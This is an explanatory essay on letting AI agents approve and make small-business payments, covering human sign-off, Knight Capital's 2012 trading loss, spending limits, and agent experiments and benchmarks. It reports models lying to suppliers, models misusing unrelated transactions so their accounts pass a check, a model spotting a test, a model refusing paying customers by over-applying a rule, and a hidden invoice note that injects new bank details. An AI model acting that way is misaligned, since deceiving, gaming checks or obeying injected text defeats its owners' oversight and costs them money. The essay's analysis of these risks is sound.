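Elish studies public perceptions of blame after widely reported accidents, not legal liability. A small firm's lost payment would rarely make the news, so the owner, employees, bank and software vendor would settle the blame among themselves. The same pattern could still arise. Suppose the invented firm's bookkeeper must approve every payment the agent prepares, and the screen shows a payee, an amount and the words "matches order". The agent has taken new bank details from an email that the bookkeeper never sees. When $45,000 goes to a fraudster, the bookkeeper's is the only human name in the approval log, even though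 the owner set up the agent and another company built it.

Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and press reports blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. A firm that keeps the agent's full records, and examines them before deciding who was at fault, gives its bookkeeper some of the same protection.

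Whether a signature creates accountability depends on what the signer could have known and done. The bookkeeper would need to see the original order and the bank details already on file, not just the agent's summary, and have enough time to compare them. They must also be free to refuse a payment without getting into trouble for the delay. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, told The Daily Upside that reviewers need to understand the calculation and have access to the information behind it, and that the company should document the review. Quiambao would also separate the employees who configure the AI from those who approve its results. In the invented firm, the bookkeeper could then answer for missing a changed account number, and the owner for letting the agent accept new bank details by email.

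Reviewers also have to keep their skills. Two of the three pilots on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had gained most of their experience in highly automated aircraft. When ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, they failed to carry out a basic recovery. Elish cites research showing that skills decline when automation takes over, but also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. An owner who has not checked invoices against orders for two years may likewise struggle to spot a bad invoice.

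These requirements take time, which is the main difficulty with a signature on every payment. Approving each payment in 30 seconds would take the owner 75 minutes a month. The owner could instead spend 15 minutes on each of the five largest payments, which is enough to find the original order and phone the supplier about a new account number.

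## The case for letting an AI decide within limits

An owner who has 150 payments to approve and spends 15 minutes on each of the five largest leaves the other 145 to somebody else. Supporters of letting an AI decide within limits would give that role to an AI agent, with the final say over payments that are small, easy to check or easy to reverse. People would decide the rest.

Letting an AI decide within limits appeals to small firms because most of their payments are small and a few large ones account for most of the money. Suppose 130 of the invented firm's 150 monthly payments average $300 and the other 20 average $4,000. An owner who reviews only those 20 sees $80,000 of the $119,000 spent, or about two thirds. Glancing at all 150 payments would take 75 minutes, and spending the same time on 20 allows nearly four minutes for each.

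An AI's limits can depend on more than the amount of money involved. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, grades decisions by how serious and hard to reverse their consequences are, and by how well someone can verify them independently. If the consequences are serious and verification is weak, people decide and the AI only gathers and summarises information. If the consequences are serious but verification is strong, the AI may prepare the action, but a person must sign. If the consequences are minor and verification is weak, a person checks the AI's output before using it. The AI may act by itself only if the consequences are minor and verification is strong, and then only within enforced limits and with a way to undo the action. Sisodia based this scheme on existing research and banks' announcements, and did not test it.

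Under this scheme the agent could pay the $840 packaging bill on its own. It could not pay a smaller $600 invoice for marketing advice, because it can't tell from a delivery record whether the advice was any good. The owner would still have to approve payment for a $45,000 machine, even though a signed order makes the purchase easy to verify.

The technology consultancy Thoughtworks takes a similar view, but suggests that irreversible actions may need a person's approval whatever their value. That is probably too strict for a small firm. The firm can't reverse a $20 stablecoin payment, but it can afford to lose $20, as long as there is also a limit on how many such payments the agent can make.

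### How companies already divide authority

Many companies write down which employees may commit company money, and how much. The table below is a made-up example for the 12-person firm before it had any AI.

| Who | May approve alone | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Supplies up to $200 from an existing supplier | Everything else |
| Office manager | Bills up to $1,000 that match an order | New suppliers and long contracts |
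| Owner | Anything up to $25,000 | Larger payments |
| Owner and bookkeeper together | Payments above $25,000 | Nothing |

Supporters of limits would give the agent its own spending limit, close to the office manager's. Jonathan Hall, a departing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made a similar comparison in November 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Hall said that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but that delegation is old, and so is the risk that the delegate's aims differ from those of the person who delegated. Gong draws on the same economic theory, in which people delegate when acting for themselves is costly or they lack information, as investors do with brokers and asset managers. Gong aims to enlarge the set of actions that an agent can safely take, rather than give it as much discretion as possible.

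The comparison with employees is weakest when spending limits are unwritten. An office manager would probably phone the owner about a $900 bill that matched an order but seemed odd. Thoughtworks points out that companies have never written down much of what experienced employees know about spending rules, so an agent may have more freedom than the office manager under the same row of the table.

### The Knight Capital failure

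Securities trading is the main precedent for letting machines commit money within limits, because trading programs send orders to stock exchanges without anyone approving each one. One famous failure happened at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million because of SMARS, a router program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

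The fault was years old. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left its code on the servers. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no working signal to stop, and did not retest it.

In July 2012 Knight's engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. They meant it to replace Power Peg, and they reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. The same setting would now start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

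From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders for each customer order it received, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not send this information to the router.

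Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not raise automatic alerts or display the limits, and it lagged in heavy trading. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

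In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. The losses nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

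Human sign-off would not have helped here, because all 212 customer orders were genuine and a reviewer would have had no reason to refuse any of them. The error arose when the router carried out the orders, and only a check on what left the router could have caught it in time.

### Why the Market Access Rule did not prevent the loss

The SEC had already adopted a rule for this danger, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), in November 2010. It requires brokers and dealers with access to the exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. Firms must document the controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The first requirements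 took effect on 14 July 2011 and the rest by the end of that November, months before Knight's loss.

The rule required Knight to build controls that could stop an order, and Knight initially judged for itself whether it had done so. Its compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

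Several of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router, but none compared the orders coming out with those going in. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight was able to build an automatic stop, since it already had one for some strategies of one trading group.

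Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data from a weekend exercise after the market reopened and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the case over the August loss. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

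### What carries over to payments

A small firm could repeat Knight's mistake if its only limit were a cap of $1,000 on each payment. An agent stuck in a loop could pay the $840 packaging bill 214 times without exceeding the cap, leaving the firm with $240. A cap on the day's total, enforced by the bank, would stop the payments after the first few. A person watching a screen is a poor substitute for such an automatic stop, because Knight's staff saw the positions growing and still could not stop them quickly.

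Automated trading is a weaker precedent for the kind of decision an AI agent may have to make. A trading program follows fixed rules and produces positions that a computer can measure. Each order that Knight's router received named a stock and a number of shares, so another program could have compared the shares ordered with the shares traded. An AI agent may have to interpret a request such as "make sure we have enough packaging for the holidays", which has no single right answer. The bank can count the dollars the agent spends, but it can't tell whether the firm wanted the boxes. A spending limit can therefore cap the loss from a misunderstanding, but it can't detect the misunderstanding.

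Gong adds that a trading algorithm usually works inside one institution, trades in one market, follows one strategy, and deals with others through brokers, exchanges or clearing members. An AI agent might buy data from one seller, analysis from another and payment services from a third, so the firm has more relationships to supervise.

The share of money lost also differs. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions because it could close them at market prices. A firm that pays a fraudster may lose the whole amount. However, a small firm can safely pause a suspicious payment for much longer than a trading firm can pause an order.

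Some of the largest trading firms seem to treat AI judgement differently from fixed rules. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The long history of automated trading is therefore weak evidence that companies can safely leave open-ended financial decisions to a language model.

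### How much authority British financial firms give AI

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, asked firms how they used AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

The regulators published a new survey on 26 October 2026, in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of them had deployed agents and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. This 2% can't be compared directly with the earlier 2%, because the earlier figure is a share of AI uses and the new one is a share of firms. The group of firms also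 changed, and the results describe only those that took part.

Agents with limits were much more common than agents with broad autonomy in 2026. Of the firms, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval only for certain actions. But no more than 9% expected to use agents within the next year for sensitive work such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. These firms therefore accept giving agents different degrees of authority, but mostly not over payments. Their caution may partly reflect regulation and the size of their transactions, neither of which applies to a $300 bill at a 12-person company.

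Another survey suggests that firms give agents much more freedom. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Autonomy probably has different meanings in the two surveys. An agent that files documents under fixed rules could count as autonomous in one but fall well short of broad autonomy in the other.

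### Permitted payments that add up

A single threshold on the total value of Knight's unwanted trades could have caught them. A company's purchases can also combine to cause problems that no payment system measures. Thoughtworks warns that ten purchases, each within the rules, may together make a company dependent on one supplier, expose its data to several services or leave it with overlapping contracts.

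Suppose the invented firm's agent signs up for 12 software tools at $90 a month each, all on one-year contracts. No payment is close to $1,000, and the monthly total of $1,080 would fall within most sensible caps, yet the firm has committed to spending $12,960. The cap misses this because it counts payments only as they fall due, and the firm took on the whole obligation when the agent accepted the contracts.

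Thoughtworks would have the controls assess each purchase against everything the agent has already done, taking into account renewal terms, exclusivity and the cost of switching suppliers, though it acknowledges that these are hard to put into rules. A simpler remedy is for a person to review all of the month's purchases and new contracts at once. Approving each payment separately would not solve the problem, because an owner who approves 12 subscriptions on 12 different days can also miss the total.

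The effect can extend beyond one company. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, just by responding to one another's trades. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that agents reacting the same way to the same events could make markets more volatile. The Bank is considering automatic stops for the whole market, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. A cap on one firm's agent can't prevent these effects, although they matter far more for trading and pricing than for paying a packaging bill.

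### Limits that loosen

People who want a signature on every payment may also worry that owners will loosen the limits over time. That prediction is plausible, because each request for approval interrupts the owner, and each month without a mistake makes the interruptions seem less necessary. Meow's customers can already choose higher thresholds and fewer approval steps.

A clean record also gives an owner only limited grounds for raising the agent's limit. After 1,000 payments without an error, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper end of the plausible error rate at 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3%, if the payments are similar and independent. If the owner then hands over the 20 larger payments each month as well, an agent with that error rate would make about two mistakes in three years on payments averaging $4,000. It would make more if large payments are harder to judge than small ones.

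Limits can loosen by accident. Knight disabled Power Peg's counter in 2005 while changing something else, and discovered the consequences seven years later. A firm that changes its bank, accounting software or agent could lose a limit the same way, and would not find out unless it tried a payment that the limit should block.

### Whether limits waste the automation

Supporters of full autonomy object that such limits are too strict. If an agent has to stop whenever a decision is large or unusual, the owner must stay available, and the agent helps least with the decisions that most need good judgement.

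Part of this objection applies only to requiring a signature on every payment, which Thoughtworks says would remove the practical value of autonomy. Breeden also thinks that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants in discussions with regulated firms in late 2025 wanted more testing and monitoring, and guardrails around what AI systems do. Sheldon Mills of the FCA expects agents to manage customers' finances "within agreed limits", according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). All of these positions are compatible with letting an agent make some decisions alone.

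Under the limits assumed earlier, the invented firm's agent would pay 130 of the 150 bills without interrupting anyone. It would still find the orders and prepare the transfers for the other 20. On these large payments, the firm would give up speed and any advantage the agent's judgement might have over the owner's. If a supplier offered $12,000 of stock at 10% off until midnight and the owner was asleep, the firm would miss the chance to save $1,200.

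## How well AI systems manage a business's money

The better an AI agent's judgement, the more a firm gives up by not letting it make large payments. Most of the evidence on that judgement comes from experiments in which an agent runs a whole small business, so it also reflects how well the agent chooses products, sets prices and deals with customers. Andon Labs ran or helped to run most of these experiments, some with the developer of the model being tested. Andon Labs and the developers would benefit from good results, but they have published many bad ones.

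### Project Vend's first month

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. Claudius decided what to stock and what to charge, and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

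Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but the shop lost money. Its steepest loss came after it bought many metal cubes, which had become an office joke, and priced them below what it had paid. It often quoted prices without checking what the items cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

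Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. One employee questioned the point of giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end its discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

These are mistakes of commercial judgement, and most cost a few dollars each. Claudius made a more worrying bookkeeping mistake when, for a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An agent that can invent an account number for incoming money might also invent one for an outgoing transfer.

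Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but expected better tools and instructions to fix many of the failures.

### Better tools and mostly profitable weeks

That prediction proved fairly accurate. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) described a phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

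The agent, Claudius, now had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required it to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

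It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions over the same period, and customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Claudius stopped selling so much at a loss partly because it had gained access to reliable cost records, so a small firm should not expect the same result from buying a better model alone.

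Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, and half as many items were given away. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop more than discounts because they give up the whole sale. Anthropic suspects the business made money despite Seymour Cash, and points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

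An employee proposed setting the January price of a large quantity of onions in advance. Seymour Cash, one of the two agents, drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides later settling the difference from the market price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts. A $1,000 cap on each transaction would have allowed the $260 deal, but a limit on the kind of transaction, such as allowing only purchases for immediate delivery, would have stopped it.

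Claudius did not have the final say over spending, so its profitable weeks do not show that an agent can safely have it. Anthropic gave it no access to a payment interface so that it would always check with a person before buying. It did have wide discretion over prices, discounts and refunds, and much of the trouble came from those decisions, even before Wall Street Journal reporters set out to get free goods from it.

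### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has since given agents larger budgets and more authority. An agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, manages Andon Market, the company's gift shop in San Francisco. The shop began with $100,000 and pays $7,500 a month in rent. According to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, its sales totaled $2,000, about eight days' rent, some time after it opened in spring 2026. SFGate reported that the balance had fallen to about $60,000 by September.

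Five months' rent would come to $37,500, nearly all of the $40,000 decline, and Luna's choice of stock doesn't affect the rent. The decline is therefore not a clear measure of how well Luna runs the shop. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs said that Luna can do each task in running a shop, such as buying stock and setting reasonable prices, but that turning a profit may need some further "strategic element".

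In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an AI agent that uses Google's Gemini. Mona hired two baristas, obtained permits and opened accounts with wholesalers. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money spent had gone on one-time setup costs.

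The café's sales were better at first than they were later. It took more than $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Roughly 30% of that came from two deals Mona made. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. These were good deals, but a café can't count on many like them once the novelty has worn off.

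*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in.

### Three reasons to lose money

A business run by an AI can lose money because the AI makes bad decisions, because the business is a poor one, or because the AI costs too much to run. For an owner who wants an AI to pay bills, the quality of its decisions matters most.

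Mona made many bad purchasing decisions, such as ordering 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that it bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the over-ordering on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, she explained in Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), the agent forgets placing it.

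A payment agent that forgets earlier payments could pay the same invoice twice. Accounting software can easily prevent this by keeping its own list of paid invoices and rejecting duplicates.

Mona's costliest decision may have been a seemingly routine electricity contract. Mona could not use BankID, the digital identity system that many Swedish companies require, so it favoured suppliers that did not ask for it. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract for this reason, without comparing prices. Customers could see the gloves on a shelf of Mona's mistakes, but an overpriced electricity contract would be harder to notice because the monthly bills look normal.

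Better decisions would not have saved the café by November. If nine customers spent $6 each, the café would take in $54, which would not pay one barista for a day even if Mona ordered exactly the right amount of bread. The AI costs are also misleading on their own, since almost any cost looks large beside $54. To isolate the quality of Mona's decisions, someone would have to run the same café with a human manager and compare the results.

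### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

A newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, removes some of these problems by giving several models the same amount of money. The models think up their own businesses and run them with real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three current models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each. Every business had a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, and the rules allowed no human help.

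All 15 had lost money after 77 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it applied a rule about 24-hour delivery too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 sold far more, but only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. One of its businesses, which printed funeral programmes, took in $338 from two orders but lost $503, the most of all 15 businesses.

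Three days is too short to judge a new business, because it has to pay for advertising before it gets any repeat customers. The losses also leave out the cost of running the models. But the ranking shows why the money left in the account can be a misleading measure of an agent's performance. An agent that paid none of the packaging firm's invoices would also leave the customer with a healthy balance, but the firm would eventually stop sending boxes.

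The models did better at the more basic task of controlling their spending. The worst lost about half its $1,000 and none went broke, though the short test gave them little time to do so.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

A simulation can run longer and repeat the same conditions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, trying to earn as much as possible. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. The run ends early if the model misses this payment for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

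Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the scores as of 24 September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol led with averages of $15,515 and $14,428. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, xAI's Grok 4.7 made $10,537, and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. The earlier Grok 4.3 finished with $35, less than it started with.

Running costs matter less here than in the café. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Fees cut Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381, well within the margin of error of about $1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's score. Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than the older Opus 5, but the margin of error on Opus 5's score is $2,094, so the drop may be due to chance.

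Even the best models may be far from the best possible result. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's score. This estimate does not measure how an ordinary shop owner would do.

The simulation leaves out most of what a bookkeeper does. The agent buys its own stock, so it never has to check a stranger's invoice against a colleague's order. It has no payroll to meet or loan to repay. The benchmark scores only the final balance, so it gives full credit for money made by lying to suppliers, which several of the tested models did. A real firm would have to keep dealing with those suppliers after the year ended.

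Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In November, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in the simulation, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and recalled details from the paper that described the benchmark. It also bargained weakly and ordered too little to get wholesale prices. It is unclear whether the suspicion caused the cautious orders. Its low score was a poor guide to the test with real money, in which it made 11 of the 12 sales and a close relative of the simulation's top model made none.

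### Tests closer to finance work

In June 2026, Princeton researchers introduced CEO-Bench, a test that is a little closer to a finance department's work than choosing stock for a vending machine. An AI agent runs an invented software company for 500 simulated days. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent sets prices, advertising, research spending and customer support staffing. The company pays its costs immediately but may wait weeks for revenue, and the agent can't see directly how satisfied customers are. The company goes bankrupt if its cash ever falls below zero.

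Most models went bankrupt, and only three finished with more than they started with. A simple set of fixed rules, with no AI, beat nearly all of them. Stronger models have come out since June, so the exact count is probably out of date, but the comparison with fixed rules is still useful for a small firm. Ordinary software can already pay an invoice when its number, price and quantity match an order. The owner should ask how much better an AI agent is than that software, as well as how it compares with a person.

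Cash management has produced more encouraging results. In a 2025 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai gave a general-purpose ChatGPT model the job of a bank's cash manager, who decides which payments to send now and which to hold back. Sending everything at once may leave too little for an urgent payment later in the day. Without special training, the model kept a reserve, put urgent payments first and made recommendations close to those of a careful human manager.

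The invented firm faces a simple version of this problem whenever a large customer's payment is late in a payroll week. But the researchers gave the model the relevant figures in each prompt. At a small firm, much of the difficulty is getting those figures right, since a customer's promise to pay may be in someone's email and the next tax bill may not have arrived yet. The model also only made recommendations, so the study is better evidence for using AI to advise on the timing of payments than for letting AI send them.

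In July 2025, the accounting software company Penrose published AccountingBench, which tested how accurately AI models keep a company's records. The models had to close a real software company's books month by month over a year, and Penrose compared their figures with an accountant's. The best models came close in the early months, but their small errors carried over into later months and accumulated. Some models used unrelated transactions to make the accounts pass a check.

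Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates should not be used to judge today's models, but the way they failed still matters. A wrong entry in January becomes part of February's opening balance, so the books can become less accurate each month even if the agent gets 99% of entries right. A person who reconciles the accounts with the bank every month corrects the opening balance, as long as the agent cannot alter the records to hide a mismatch. If the same agent pays the bills and keeps the books, a high score on one month's work is weak evidence that the books will stay accurate.

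### Sixty-nine people and their agents

In all of these tests, someone could see how well the AI was doing, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that people may not notice when an agent serves them badly. In the experiment, held in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. An AI model first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each agent then had $100 to spend and the final say over every deal.

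The agents bargained in ordinary language and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People rated the deals as fair, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. One participant's agent, which had not been told to avoid duplicates, bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, the difference in results probably reflects the model rather than the person or the goods.

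Opus was better at bargaining. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across the items that sold more than once, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large because the average price was only about $20. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken bicycle from the same seller for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

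The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Anthropic also asked participants to rank the results of the four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but a sample this small could also hide a real preference for Opus, so the fairness ratings are better evidence that people didn't notice the disadvantage.

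Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices, so the participants could not have closed the gap that way.

In this friendly setting, colleagues traded things they were happy to part with, using money Anthropic had given them. A business that sells to AI agents would bargain harder, so the gap could be wider in real commerce. It could also be narrower where suppliers have fixed price lists, as many do.

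A difference of $2.45 on a $20 item is about 12%. If the invented firm's agent negotiated $10,000 of purchases a month and did worse by the same proportion, the firm would lose about $1,200 a month. The bookkeeper would find nothing wrong, because every invoice would match its order and every delivery would arrive. The owner could discover the loss only by comparing the prices with others, such as quotes a person obtained for a few of the same items.

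### Judging an agent by its results

An owner who gives an agent more authority after a good year may be rewarding it for something other than good decisions. Sales may have risen because a competitor closed, or the bank balance may be high because bills are overdue. A bad year can also mislead, as Andon Market's rent shows. The owner can learn more by judging each decision on what the agent could have known at the time.

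This method suits payments better than most business decisions because many payments have a right answer, which depends on facts such as whether the firm ordered the boxes at that price. The owner could take last year's 1,800 invoices, remove the record of what the firm did with them, and have the agent recommend which to pay.

A simple accuracy score would still be misleading. If 18 of the 1,800 invoices were duplicates, overcharges or fakes, an agent that approved everything would be right 99% of the time but catch none of them. The owner should count how many of the 18 the agent catches and, separately, how many good invoices it holds up. Even if it catches all 18, the sample is so small that the share of bad invoices it misses in the long run could plausibly be as high as one in six. Adding a few hundred invoices with deliberate mistakes would make the estimate more precise, though the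 agent may behave differently if it detects the test.

The result also applies only to the agent as tested. Vendors replace models every few months, and a newer model may do worse at a particular job even if it is better at most others. The owner would have to keep the old invoices and rerun them after each change of model, tools or instructions, before the agent pays anyone again.

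## Whether an AI can be deceived or act against its owner

An AI agent that sorts last year's invoices correctly may still be deceived into paying a criminal, because few of those invoices came from someone trying to mislead an AI. The agent may also exceed its instructions, for instance by buying something the owner only asked it to price, or use dishonest means to do its job, such as lying to a supplier to get a discount. Each failure needs its own evidence, because showing that an agent is honest doesn't show that it can resist deception.

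### A false change of bank details

Suppose the invented firm receives its usual $840 packaging invoice, but a criminal has broken into the supplier's email account and altered the file. The criminal has added a note, in white type on the white background, with a new account number and an instruction for any software reading it to update the supplier's record before paying. The invoice looks normal to the owner, but the agent reads the file's text, including the note.

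Prompt injection is text hidden in an email, invoice or web page that an AI agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction. It works because a language model receives the owner's instructions and the contents of the document as one stream of text. Developers train models not to follow commands in outside documents, but the model still has to infer from wording and context which sentences are legitimate instructions. An ordinary accounting program doesn't have this weakness because it can't act on instructions written in an invoice.

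The company may lose much more than the $840. If the agent changes the stored bank details, every later payment to that supplier goes to the criminal until the supplier complains about unpaid bills, which could take a month or more.

A criminal could also deceive the agent without hidden text or a command, using an invoice that states in visible type that the supplier has changed banks. This is harder to guard against, because a model can learn to refuse commands that appear in documents, but an agent has to accept some of the facts in an invoice to process it.

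### What a signed payment mandate proves

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to record what a person has authorised an agent to buy. The records, called mandates, are cryptographically signed. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes the version Google released in April 2026. In that version, a checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and a payment mandate proves to the companies handling the money that the user authorised payment for it. Both contain the same digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed order, so a payment mandate fails verification if someone attaches it to a different order.

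Users approve the finished order if they are present, but if they will be away, they sign an open mandate in advance, with constraints such as a list of allowed payees or a maximum amount. The agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key, and the companies involved check the purchase against those constraints.

A valid mandate shows that the agent had authority, that the purchase fell within the recorded constraints, and that nobody altered the order afterwards, but not why the agent chose that order. For example, an owner might sign an open mandate for 500 boxes at up to $900, and a merchant's listing might falsely state that the usual $700 boxes are out of production. If the false listing leads the agent to buy the $890 ones, every signature is still valid.

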